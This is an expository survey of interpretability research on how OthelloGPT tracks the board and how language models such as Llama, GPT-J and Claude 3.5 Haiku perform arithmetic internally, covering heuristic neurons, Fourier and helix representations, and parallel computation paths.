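The detectors depend on a representation of the board, and part of it is easy to compute. A square outside the centre is empty until someone plays there, and then it stays occupied. Nanda and colleagues found that attention heads in the first layer pass on the list of squares already played. After this step, a probe could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy. Copying the list of moves comes close to a general rule for occupancy.

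Working out whose disc is on a square is much harder. A person would replay the game and update the board after every move, which could take 60 steps. OthelloGPT has only eight layers, and information at one move can reach later moves only through the layers above. If the sixth layer completes the board after move 20, only the seventh and eighth layers can use that board when they process move 21. The network therefore has to work from partial results.

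Lin and colleagues traced one rule that the model appears to use in its first two layers. If the opponent has just played at A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, the model shifts its representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours" (the opponent's). These squares form a line down the board from A4, so the rule is often right. It is wrong when, for example, B4 already belonged to the opponent and C4 still belongs to the player to move. The move at A4 then captures nothing in that column, but the rule still pushes C4 towards "yours". In such cases, the model took more layers to reach the correct state.

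This rule only approximates the flanking rule, since it checks whether squares are occupied but not whose discs are on them. Lin and colleagues also found that the model's estimates of individual squares often rose and fell from layer to layer, as they would if many imperfect rules were pushing them up or down. Their best guess is that the model computes the board with a bundle of independent heuristics, but they could not rule out that a single succinct algorithm also operates alongside them.

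Some evidence suggests wider mechanisms. Nanda and colleagues found linear directions that mark the discs captured by the latest move. Subtracting the direction for one captured square moved the model's predictions towards those for a board without that capture, and reduced the average number of errors from 1.69 to 0.49. Singh and colleagues cite work by Maar on "flip" circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to later ones and do not fit simple rules about the board. There is also less evidence for local heuristics here than for legal moves, where researchers have described hundreds of neurons.

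### Shortcuts near the end of the game

Nanda and colleagues found that, from about move 30, the legal moves were sometimes correct in an earlier layer than the full board. This should not happen if the model always derives legal moves from the finished board. It became more common as the game went on, and it still happened when they required only the squares that made those moves legal to be correct.

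Their explanation is that fewer empty squares remain late in the game and a larger share of them are legal moves, so cruder clues become useful. For example, an empty square surrounded by the player's discs might be a good guess. Lin and colleagues also found neurons that mainly respond to the move number. These could help in a similar way, because corners are impossible to reach in the first few moves and much more likely to be legal near the end.

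The model still uses its internal board late in the game. When Nanda and colleagues edited the board after move 30, the errors fell from 1.99 to 0.11. The shortcuts may provide an early answer that later layers refine using the board, much as the short-range units in the LSTM worked alongside a stored record of whether the subject was singular or plural.

OthelloGPT also becomes less reliable towards the end of the game. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) divided illegal moves into three kinds: moves to an occupied square, moves that capture nothing, and moves legal only for the other player. The probability that OthelloGPT gave to illegal moves was low for most of the game but rose to 7.1% by move 58. Shortcuts could explain the rise, but so could an inaccurate internal board, because Nanda and colleagues' probes also became less accurate late in the game. A separate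 version trained on championship games can give different predictions for the same board reached by different moves, according to a study that Cao and colleagues cite.

Cao and colleagues trained linear probes that distinguish legal moves from illegal ones and tell the three kinds of illegal move apart. A direction that meant "this move captures nothing" for every square would be a natural part of a shared flanking rule. But the model has to separate legal from illegal moves to make its predictions, so the probes could be picking up the combined output of many separate detectors. The team leaves causal tests of these directions to future work.

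### Whether a parallel network could do otherwise

In the comments on Lin and colleagues' post, a reader objected that a general algorithm might look like a bundle of heuristics when a network runs it in parallel. The reader's example was an electronic circuit for addition, in which each part performs a simple logical operation and only the whole circuit adds. Similarly, a program for finding legal moves might use a short loop that repeats the same check for every square and direction. A parallel machine could perform all the checks at once, and anyone who examined it would find hundreds of local operations and no loop.

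The design of OthelloGPT makes some repetition hard to avoid. A transformer reuses the same weights for every token, but this model represents the whole board in the activations of a single token. A neuron that checks the line from C6 through D5 to E4 cannot also check the next line along, so the network needs another neuron or combination of neurons for that line. If the network instead received an image of the board with one token for each square, it could apply the same weights to every square. Another reader proposed this experiment, and someone replied with a prediction that such a network would learn an exact algorithm.

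The first reader suggested that a set of local checks could still count as an algorithm if a short description generates the whole set. The checks for legal moves can be described this way, as looking in every direction from every empty square for opposing discs followed by one of the player's own. If OthelloGPT had learned this rule in parallel form, it should have a detector for every pattern, and the detectors should work equally well everywhere on the board.

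The evidence fits this prediction only partly. The known detectors respond to most of the patterns that the rule generates. But more than half the neurons in the sixth layer do not fit a short rule, and the squares near the centre behave differently from the rest. The heuristic for A4 is harder to reconcile with the prediction because it can give wrong results. Even those errors may result from the network's design, since it has to start estimating who owns each disc before it has finished working out the earlier captures.

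In modular addition, the neurons also looked like narrow heuristics, but they followed one formula and together computed a quantity that covered every sum. For Othello, researchers have found neither an equivalent quantity for flanking nor a formula that predicts a neuron's weights from the position and direction of its line.

Even a perfect set of detectors would not meet Davies's standard for the flanking rule. If the network had 960 identical checks, one for each pattern, and researchers altered one, the other 959 would still work as before. A short description can cover all the checks without their sharing a cause. The parallel-network argument therefore shows that a collection of local detectors can be exact and complete, but not that it contains a causal common factor for flanking.

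The four test questions give different results for the two steps:

| Question | From the board to legal moves, through the state of a square | From the moves to the board, through the flanking rule |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Yes, the moves that depend on a square draw on its stored state, though shortcuts also contribute late in the game | No known mechanism covers captures in every line |
| Uniform effect | Yes, edits change the predicted moves almost exactly as the rules require | Untested for a shared mechanism, since edits to the capture signal changed one square at a time |
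| Specificity | Good, since moves that do not depend on the square usually stay the same | Untested for a shared mechanism |
| Sufficiency | High when researchers hold the edit in place across several layers | Unknown |

OthelloGPT therefore meets the standard for the state of each square, but researchers have not shown that it does so for flanking, either when it updates the board or when it selects legal moves. In Evans's terms, the model resembles a speaker who has one state for each word but no separate state for the way words combine. Davies's test of revision could provide better evidence. Researchers could train the model further on games where a new capture rule applies only to lines on the left half of the board. If one mechanism handles flanking everywhere, the model should also apply the new rule on the right half.

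## Arithmetic in language models: neurons that act as narrow heuristics

Many of the neurons that OthelloGPT uses to find legal moves respond to only a few board patterns. When language models do arithmetic, some of their neurons respond to similarly limited patterns in the numbers, such as a result between 150 and 180. Nikankin and colleagues studied these neurons in four open language models and concluded that the models rely on a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers.

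Each prompt had four tokens: a whole number from 0 to 300, an operator, another number in the same range and an equals sign. Division ignored remainders, so 45 ÷ 4 was 11. The answer also had to be a single token, which ruled out negative numbers and numbers above about 1,000 for the Llama models or 520 for the other two. The models therefore had to produce the answer in one step, without writing out any working.

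| Model | + | − | × | ÷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 97% | 96% | 84% | 92% |
| Llama3-70B | 97% | 99% | 99% | 73% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 30% | 4% | 27% | 75% |
| GPT-J | 23% | 9% | 46% | 64% |

The division scores of Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J are less impressive than they look, because half of the division prompts have the answer 0. The search for the circuit used only prompts that the model answered correctly, which for Pythia included one subtraction prompt in 25.

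### From 226 − 68 to 158

To find the circuit, the team patched one component's activations at a time from one prompt into another, for example from "21 + 17 =" into "226 – 68 =". They scored each component by averaging the relative rise in the probability of 38 and the relative fall in the probability of 158. If a patch raised 38 from 0.1% to 0.3% and lowered 158 from 90% to 60%, the rise would be 2 times the old probability and the fall 0.5 times the new one, giving a score of 1.25.

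In Llama3-8B, the components with high scores fit together in three steps:

1. **Describe each number.** The first layer's MLP adds information to each token separately. One of its neurons responds to numbers above 100, for example, and another to numbers that end in 8.
2. **Bring the inputs together.** One attention head copies information about 226 to the equals sign, another does the same for the minus sign, and a third for 68. Blocking earlier movement of information to those tokens made no difference, so each head carries information about only one token.
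3. **Raise the scores of possible answers.** From layer 16 onwards, MLPs at the equals sign add to the logits of number tokens. A linear probe could read the answer accurately only at this position, and only from about this layer.

One neuron in layer 24 is highly active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. If the correct answer is 158, it also raises the logits of wrong answers such as 151 and 179. Suppose that a second neuron raises the logits of numbers ending in 8, and a third raises those of numbers with 5 in the tens place. Then 158 is the only number whose logit all three neurons raise, although each neuron also raises the logits of other numbers.

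The circuit's score of 0.96 is for what the team calls faithfulness, which is based on a ratio of logits, not on the share of prompts answered correctly. The team ablated everything outside the circuit, divided the right answer's logit by the highest logit of any token, and rescaled the result so that a fully ablated model scores 0 and the intact model scores 1. If the right answer had a logit of 19.5 and a wrong one had 20, the ratio would be 0.975, but the model would still give the wrong answer.

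This circuit also included every MLP in full, so its score mainly shows that a few attention heads are enough. Addition, subtraction and division each needed six heads, and multiplication needed 20. The evidence about neurons comes from a further test, in which the team ranked those in each later layer by patching them one at a time. Keeping the top 200 in each layer, about 1.5%, was enough for high faithfulness.

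### The types of heuristic

The team recorded each neuron's activation for every pair of numbers to see which inputs it responds to. They also converted what each neuron adds to the residual stream directly into token scores to see which answers it promotes.

The heuristic neurons fall into two kinds. A direct heuristic neuron responds to a pattern in both inputs and raises the logits of matching answers. For example, one responds when the result is between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of answers in that range. An indirect heuristic neuron usually responds to one input, such as a first number of 100 or less. The tokens it favours look unrelated to the answer, so later neurons probably use its output.

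| Type | Pattern | Example | Tokens the example favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | An input or the result lies in an interval | Addition, result from 240 to 270 | 254, 255, 253 |
| Remainder | An input or the result leaves a certain remainder | Subtraction, result divisible by 8 | 192, 384, 288 |
| Digit pattern | An input or the result has certain digits | Addition, 6 in the tens place of the result | 164, 163, 464 |
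| Equal inputs | The two numbers are the same | Subtraction of a number from itself | 0 |
| Several results | The answer is one of two to four values (division only) | Division, result 4, 5 or 7 | 4, 5, 7 |

An automatic procedure then compared each of the top 3,200 neurons for an operator with a long list of such patterns. For example, 4,216 of the possible subtraction prompts have a result from 150 to 180. The procedure took the 4,216 prompts with the highest scores for a neuron, and if at least 60% had a result in that range, it labelled the neuron with that pattern. For direct heuristics, the score combined the neuron's activation with how strongly it favoured the right answer. A neuron could have several labels, and 91% of the top neurons received at least one.

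Nikankin and colleagues treat the four operators as separate circuits at this level because they report that roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operator are unique to it. This figure overstates how separate the circuits are. It comes from comparing operators in pairs, where an average of 54% of the neurons important for at least one operator were important for both. With 3,200 important neurons for each operator, a typical pair shares about 2,240, or 70% of each operator's neurons.

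### Removing heuristics

The team tested the labels by setting all neurons of one heuristic type to zero. Accuracy on prompts that fitted that heuristic's pattern fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it usually fell less on other prompts. A 29-point drop is modest for a mechanism responsible for every prompt with a certain pattern.

Nikankin and colleagues give two explanations. Many of the neurons miss some of the prompts they should respond to. For example, a neuron that should respond when the first number is even might be inactive for 226 − 68. Each prompt also fits several heuristics, so when one is missing, the others still support the right answer.

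In a second experiment, the researchers chose a set of neurons to remove for each prompt. For 226 − 68, for example, they listed the heuristics that fit the two inputs or the answer, then removed the neurons that best matched those heuristics. This lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons whose labels did not fit the prompt. The labels therefore predict which neurons a prompt depends on.

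However, either a bundle of heuristics or a general rule could produce this result. Neurons whose labels fit a prompt are more likely to be active for it and to favour its answer, so removing them should do more harm than removing other neurons in the modular-addition network too.

To explain the model's mistakes, the team compared 50 prompts that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The prompts it got wrong had slightly more matching heuristic neurons on average, so a shortage of heuristics was not the cause. But on those prompts, the neurons contributed slightly less in total to the right answer's logit. The comparison is incomplete because it leaves out the contributions to wrong answers, and a mistake depends on the difference between the two.

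A later intervention supports the idea that many errors occur because the model promotes the right answer too weakly. In *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025) studied 388 additions for which Llama3-8B gave the wrong last digit. They corrected 213 of them by suppressing neurons for the wrong digit and adjusting neurons for the right one, which required knowing the right digit.

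### Heuristics during training

Small networks that grok modular addition first memorise answers, then replace them with a general method. Nikankin and colleagues looked for a similar change in Pythia-6.9B, whose developers published copies saved during training. They examined copies saved 10,000 steps apart, from step 23,000, when the model first did arithmetic well by its own standards, to the end of training at step 143,000.

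The heuristics did not appear to replace an earlier mechanism. The final heuristics emerged gradually, and those already present at each stage of training accounted for an average of 79% of what all the heuristics contributed at that stage. Removing 25 matching neurons per layer reduced accuracy to nearly zero at every stage. If another mechanism had produced the early answers, the model should have kept some of its accuracy.

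This history covers a model that ended training with 30% accuracy on addition and 4% on subtraction, so it may be better evidence of how a model begins to learn arithmetic than of how it becomes competent. An earlier mechanism could also have disappeared before step 23,000.

### How far to trust the labels

Nikankin and colleagues chose the heuristic types by looking at activation patterns, and they acknowledge that this limits them to patterns people can recognise. Sasaki and colleagues instead defined the correct rule and the heuristics from the task, then compared them as explanations. Nikankin and colleagues did not compare their heuristics with a general rule for addition in this way.

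The 60% threshold is easier to meet for broad patterns than for narrow ones. Only about 9% of the subtraction prompts have results from 150 to 180, so an unrelated neuron would be very unlikely to reach 60% for that pattern. But the first number is even in half of the addition prompts, so a neuron unrelated to evenness would score about 50%, and a slight tendency toward even numbers could be enough for the label. Still, the matches are not arbitrary, since no neuron matched a pattern based on remainders after division by 12, 14, or any number from 16 up, apart from the digit patterns for 10 and 100.

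Du and colleagues confirmed that a small set of neurons is essential for addition. Setting 320 of them to zero reduced Llama3-8B's accuracy from 92% to 0.3%, while removing 320 random neurons did not lower it. But when they applied the matching method with their own categories, which covered single digits of the result, only 66 of the 320 neurons (about 20%) received a label. The shorter list of categories partly explains why this figure is below 91%. Du and colleagues also describe ranking prompts by activation alone, without considering which answers the neuron favours.

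Another weakness of the method is that it looks only at the prompts with a neuron's highest scores. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined this problem for neurons in general in Google's Gemma 3 4B. At their highest activations, neurons were about as easy to interpret as the features of transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate an MLP with more interpretable parts. Across the full range of activation, the neurons were clearly harder to interpret and responded to several unrelated things. A label such as "results from 150 to 180" may therefore describe a neuron's strongest responses but miss much of what it does on other prompts.

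The labels also change with the format of the problem. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama-3 models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code. Many of the most important neurons were the same in all three formats. In the largest model, Llama-3-8B, these shared neurons received exactly the same heuristic labels in every format only 31% of the time on average (54% for addition and 20% for multiplication), though the labels overlapped more than chance would explain.

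Other results from that study are clearer. For addition and subtraction, the model kept nearly all of its performance on the faithfulness measure when 100 to 500 of the highest-ranked shared neurons per layer were left intact and the other late-layer neurons' activations were replaced with their averages. Removing only the shared neurons quickly destroyed that performance. Naganna and colleagues also tested calculations that a model got right in one format but wrong as symbols. Inserting the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. But the late layers already contain the answer, so the transfer may have just copied it. These results show that the neurons carry the answer in every format, but not how they compute it.

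### Neurons as parts of a column method

Most of the labels describe the result rather than the inputs. Among the Llama-3-8B neurons that all formats share, about 79% of the labels for symbolic addition refer to the result's range, remainder, digits or exact value, according to Naganna and colleagues' counts. A neuron can respond to such a property only if it, or an earlier part of the model, has combined the two inputs, and calling the neuron a heuristic doesn't explain how that happens.

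*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found the same kinds of neuron in a later version of Llama, using a different tracing method and 10,000 additions of numbers below 100. Some neurons responded to the last digit of the sum, others to its tens digit or to whether the sum was even.

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) propose in *Modular Arithmetic* that such neurons could be fragments of the column method that children learn, which adds the units, tens and hundreds separately. A neuron for results from 200 to 290 would mostly track the hundreds digit, and one for results that leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 5 would track the units digit.

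To find the neurons for each column, the team measured how well a neuron's activation distinguished different sums in that column. The additions 157 + 431, 237 + 361 and 767 + 211 all have 7 + 1 in the units column, so a units neuron should respond to them similarly. The team then copied the activations of one column's neurons from one prompt into another. Replacing the units activations in 347 + 231 = 578 with those from 261 + 512 = 773 should change only the last digit, giving 573.

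| Model | Units swap succeeds | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

Failed swaps rarely changed the other digits. The swaps are better evidence of structure than ablation because they changed the answers in the way the column method predicts. But the groups were large, together covering about 60% of the MLP neurons in each layer of Llama 3 8B. A column's group could also be a lookup table for the 100 possible pairs of digits. Swapping its activations would then transfer the stored answer and produce the same result.

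Baeumel and colleagues excluded carrying, the step that makes the column method work for all numbers, from their main experiment. In a further test, they inserted the activations of the units-digit neurons from 347 + 415 = 762, where 7 + 5 produces a carry. If those neurons also sent the carry to the next column, the answer 578 should change to 582. The probability of 572 rose much more than that of 582, so something else in the model must handle carries. Until researchers know what that is, they can't say that the model has the complete column method.

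How a model splits numbers into tokens may matter here. Nikankin and colleagues expect a model with one token per digit might work differently, since the methods people use depend on separating digits. Such a model also has an easier task at each step. For 347 + 231 = 578, Gemma 2 9B first has to produce only the 5. Baeumel and colleagues found that, at this step, most neurons in its later layers were sensitive to the hundreds column and none to the units.

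*Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports that a small transformer trained on multiplication represents carries explicitly. Its training format put a blank token before each digit of the answer, and the model stored the carry at that position. According to the paper, this is compatible with the findings on large language models, because their training data never required them to learn a systematic carry. The result shows that a transformer can learn this part of the algorithm, but not that Llama has learned it.

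### Whether all additions have anything in common

Each type of heuristic covers only a narrow pattern, so a general rule for addition would require something else that plays a causal role in every sum. The three attention heads that bring the inputs together take part in every addition, but they are not an adding mechanism, because they only supply the inputs and do the same for the other operators.

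A better candidate is a group of 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found them in *Arithmetic in the Wild* while studying questions such as "what month is six months after August?". The model first adds 6 and 8, because August is the eighth month, and then converts 14 to February. The same neurons, or some of them, do the addition for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary numbers up to 100.

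Setting the 28 neurons to zero cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. Removing all the other neurons in that layer instead left accuracy at 86%. Most of the additional errors occurred when both numbers were large, so the 28 probably exclude some neurons that matter for large sums.

The team also swapped the sum between tasks at this layer. Inserting the state from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months usually made the model answer "February". They also did the reverse, inserting states from months questions into unrelated additions. The state from the question about August, for example, should make the model answer 14. Across all the months questions, the model gave the expected sum in just over 60% of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high, such as 114. Since the two tasks require different kinds of answer, copying a finished answer can't explain these results.

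Some of the 28 neurons individually look like Nikankin and colleagues' heuristics. One is active when an even and an odd number are added, and another when both numbers are even. Removing these two shifted probability to neighbouring numbers of the wrong parity. But the neurons form groups, and each group's combined contributions give the sum's remainder after division by 2, 5, 10 or a larger number. The groups do this by placing numbers on circles, as the modular-addition network does.

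| Question | One type of heuristic | The 28 neurons in layer 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Only prompts that fit its pattern, and not all of those | Additions of numbers, months, weekdays and hours, with weaker evidence for large numbers |
| Uniform effect | Partly, since adjusting neurons for a chosen last digit usually produces it in Llama3-8B | Untested for the neurons themselves, though swapping the sum at this layer often works |
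| Specificity | Partial, since removing it also harms other prompts | Good reuse across tasks, but those tasks all require addition |
| Sufficiency | No, a prompt needs several types | High within layer 18, with all other layers intact |

The entry for uniform effect in the first column comes from Du and colleagues, who set the top 50 neurons for the original last digit to zero and the top 50 for another digit to their usual activations for that digit. The answer then ended in the new digit in 81% of cases. The same method succeeded in 68% of cases for the tens digit, and in 39% for the hundreds digit even with 100 neurons for each value. For the last digit in a smaller Llama model and in Llama3-70B, the success rate was below 50%.

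Nikankin and colleagues' evidence therefore supports their description of individual neurons better than their conclusion about the whole mechanism. The neurons respond to narrow patterns, and the right answer depends on many of them together. Because a single neuron contributes to hundreds or thousands of answers, the main method can't be a literal lookup table, but it could still be a general rule for addition. Feucht and colleagues' results suggest that at least one step of addition has a shared mechanism, and that some of the apparent heuristics may be parts of it.

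## Rival accounts of arithmetic in language models: circles, helices and parallel paths

A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 could be an independent rule of thumb, or one of several neurons that together place the sum on a circle with ten positions, one for each last digit. The labels Nikankin and colleagues gave neurons fit either description, so other teams have studied how language models represent whole numbers and how later layers use that representation.

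### Rough size and exact remainders

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on addition questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers up to 260. The model then answered 99.7% of new questions correctly. They also converted the residual stream into an answer after every layer. Between layers 20 and 30, the answers were mostly wrong but often within 10 of the right one, so the model seemed to approach the answer gradually.

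The team then split each layer's contribution to the logits into waves across the possible answers, each repeating after a distance called its period. For 15 + 93 = 108, a wave with a period of 2 can raise the logits of all the even answers, and one with a period of 10 can raise those of all the answers ending in 8. A wave with a period of several hundred raises a broad range of neighbouring answers. The strongest short waves had periods near 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. In this example, the five strongest waves in the final logits were enough to make 108 the top answer.

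To test whether the model depends on these waves, the team removed either the long ones or the short ones (periods of about 10 or less) and measured accuracy again.

| Waves removed | From attention only | From MLPs only | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long (rough size) | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short (remainders) | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The model made the expected errors. It usually kept the right last digit but missed by 10, 50 or 100 when the long waves were removed from its MLPs, and it missed by less than 6 when the short waves were removed from its attention layers. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the MLPs mainly estimate the size of the answer while the attention layers mainly work out remainders. The bottom row of the table suggests a less strict division. Removing the short waves from the MLPs did almost no harm on its own, but it cut accuracy from 78% to 27% when they had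 already been removed from the attention layers, so the MLPs provide a substantial backup for the attention layers.

The short waves came from the model's earlier training on ordinary text. When the team trained GPT-2 XL from random weights on the same sums, it reached 94.4% accuracy, had no strong short waves, and its wrong answers were often off by one. A smaller GPT-2 trained from random weights reached only 54%, but it reached 100% in all five runs when the team gave it fixed number embeddings from a model already trained on text.

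GPT-J and Phi-2 had similar waves without extra training on addition. With four worked examples in the prompt, 93% of GPT-J's wrong answers and 73% of Phi-2's were off by a multiple of 10.

### Numbers on a helix

A circle for last digits cannot distinguish 5 from 95. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose that models represent numbers on a helix, which resembles a spiral staircase. The position around the staircase gives the last digit, and the height gives the size. Their full version has four circles and one straight line, so it describes a number *a* with nine values:

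*a*, and cos(2π*a*/T) and sin(2π*a*/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on sums of two numbers below 100. GPT-J got 80.5% of these right, compared with 23% on the larger numbers that Nikankin and colleagues used.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, they gave the model a sum with the wrong first number. They then replaced the activations at that number's token with the fitted helix's values for the right number, and measured how much the right answer's logit rose. The table compares this with other replacements, each at its best layer.

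| Replacement for the first number's activations | Rise in the right answer's logit | Share of the full effect |
|---|---|---|
| The actual activations for the right number | 8.34 | 100% |
| Helix | 7.21 | 86% |
| The four circles without the line | 6.83 | 82% |
| The nine directions in which the activations vary most | 6.13 | 73% |
| A polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 | 37% |

The helix also worked for numbers that Kantamneni and Tegmark had left out when fitting it, but a helix fitted after they shuffled the order of the numbers had no effect. These controls make it unlikely that the formula is flexible enough to fit any set of activations.

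They argue that GPT-J adds with a version of the Clock, the circular method of the modular-addition networks:

1. **Represent each number.** Its own token carries its helix.
2. **Bring the helices together.** Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both to the last token.
3. **Combine them.** The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 produce the helix for the sum.
4. **Read off the answer.** The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 and a few heads turn this helix into logits.

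Five of the 20 most important heads mainly pass on a sum that earlier MLPs have computed. The attention layers in GPT-2 XL may do the same, supplying the remainders to the logits without computing them.

### Why the errors are multiples of ten

Suppose the four circles counted equally. Comparing the position of the sum with that of each possible answer, as the Clock does, would give these scores for 36 + 59:

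| Answer | T = 2 | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **95** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **4** |
| 94 or 96 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 93 or 97 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.49 |
| 85 or 105 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 195 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The largest circle barely separates 95 from 94 and 96, but the smaller circles separate them clearly. None of the circles separates 95 from 195, which is one reason to expect a straight-line component too. Among numbers below 195, 85 and 105 are the hardest to distinguish from the correct answer, 95, because they share its position on three of the four circles.

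GPT-J's mistakes fit this pattern. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. Kantamneni and Tegmark trace these errors to the final step, where answers 10 apart receive similar scores and smaller answers have a slight advantage. They first suspected failed carries, but the answers that were 10 too low did not involve a carry significantly more often than other errors.

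A model could in principle add along a straight line, without circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this by fitting a line to GPT-J's number representations. The line fit very closely, but for sums below 100, adding along it gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80% of the time. Small errors of position matter less when several circles encode the same answer.

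### What the helix leaves unexplained

The third step is the weak point in this account. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs use trigonometric identities, but they could not isolate that computation. They found that formulas built from waves in *a*, *b* and *a + b* describe the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons fairly well. Replacing the neurons' real inputs with these formulas preserved about 75% of the performance those neurons support. In the small modular-addition network, similar formulas replaced most of the neurons with almost no drop in performance.

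The account also fits Llama-3.1-8B less well. The model's representations of the input numbers lie on a helix, but the helix for the sum explains less of what happens at the last token. Kantamneni and Tegmark think this may be because Llama's MLPs are gated, meaning each neuron multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs.

The trigonometric identities require multiplication, and Feucht and colleagues found neurons in Llama that seem to use it this way. On questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 addition neurons in layer 18 read one number through the gate and the other through the second weighted sum. For example, one neuron's gate responds when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and its other half responds when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. But on plain addition, all 28 neurons read both numbers through both halves, so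 the separation is not visible.

The team also turned the circles directly. For "What is four months after March?", the sum is 7 and the answer is July, so setting the circles to 6 should make the model answer June. Such changes moved the answers as expected for months, weekdays and hours, even though the directions came from ordinary addition. The circles had to be about ten times their natural size, which suggests that other signals also influence the answer. For this reason, Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, the research company's own account of the work, calls the story "compelling, but incomplete".

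These experiments also show that a model can add correctly and still give the wrong answer. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B gets every months question right when the sum is 12 or less, but 36.3% when the test includes sums up to 96. When Feucht and colleagues transferred the model's internal state from failed months questions into ordinary additions, the right sum appeared 63% of the time. For "twenty months after October", the model often reached the correct sum, 30, but could not convert it into a month.

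*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) found that probes on a small Llama model trained further on arithmetic could read the last digit of each input but could barely read the last digit of the sum. Orderly circular representations of the inputs are therefore not evidence that a model adds by rotating them.

### Two paths to 95

Anthropic studied addition in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku without assuming that numbers lie on circles. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), part of its Transformer Circuits Thread, the company used a transcoder to divide the model's activity into sparse features, then traced which features led to the answer. For 36 + 59, it found two main paths:

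- **Rough size.** Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92.
- **Last digit.** Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a "6 plus 9" feature, which leads to a feature for sums ending in 5.

Suppose the rough path narrows the answer to the ten numbers from 88 to 97, and the other path gives a last digit of 5. Only 95 fits both. Any ten consecutive numbers contain each last digit once, so the two paths together always pick out one answer. The model needs no separate carry, because the rough estimate comes from the full numbers being added and already includes their units digits. If the estimate were too low, at 82 to 91, the same last digit would give 85, again an error of 10.

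A companion paper in the Transformer Circuits Thread tested the paths by reversing the sign of individual features. Reversing last-digit features disrupted the last-digit path and left the size estimate mostly intact, while reversing the features for approximate size did the opposite. With the "ends in 6" feature reversed, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the units column. By the same logic, reversing the "ends in 9" feature should have produced 92, but the model answered 91. These results are good evidence that the paths are separate, but weaker evidence about how the last-digit path computes its result.

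When asked how it got 95, the model replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The traced features contained no such steps. Anthropic proposes that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through a different process. The tracing method misses part of the model's activity, so it cannot rule out a carry, but the model's description is not evidence of one.

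The "6 plus 9" feature also works outside sums. Anthropic found it active in tables of astronomical observations, where a period that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes would end at minute 45. It was also active in citations of the journal *Polymer*, which began in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, matching the last digit of 9 plus 9.

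### Carrying and longer numbers

A size estimate has to be accurate to within about ten, which becomes harder as numbers grow. The column method avoids this problem but needs carries, and one carry can cause another in the next column. In 445 + 555, the units add up to 10, and the carry raises the tens from 9 to 10, which produces another carry. A language model also writes the leading digits first, so it has to anticipate carries from digits it has not yet written.

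Small transformers trained only on arithmetic can learn versions of the column method. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, found that a one-layer model handled the digits in parallel streams, used different algorithms for different positions, and did badly on a rare type of sum. *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained* (2024) found that models trained on both addition and subtraction used some of the same circuits for both.

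Larger models also show signs of carrying. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) cites Yu and Ananiadou, who found attention heads that route carries in language models with about seven billion weights, and Kruthoff, who found that LLaMA models of similar size add the columns and pass on the carries in different layers. By contrast, Baeumel and colleagues found that the units-digit neurons they identified did not carry on their own, and that the most important neurons for each digit overlapped by only 9% to 20% between addition and subtraction. The sharing in small models may therefore not extend to Llama.

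A model may use both methods. Llama-3.1-8B represents every number up to 999 as a single token, so it could add within a token by combining the numbers' sizes and remainders, and carry only between tokens. Researchers could test this by comparing sums in which the same carry either stays within a token or crosses into the next one.

Multiplication fits the helix less well. When Kantamneni and Tegmark repeated their patching experiment on GPT-J with "*a* × 1.5", the helix recovered 66% of the full effect, compared with 85% for the nine directions of greatest variation. The helix recovered 95% for "*a* − 23". GPT-J must therefore use information about the numbers that the helix doesn't capture when it multiplies.

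Long multiplication also requires combining digits that are far apart. In 347 × 231, the hundreds digit of the answer depends on 3 × 1, 4 × 3 and 7 × 2, as well as a carry. Feucht and colleagues cite Bai and others, who attribute transformers' difficulty with multiplication to such long-range dependencies.

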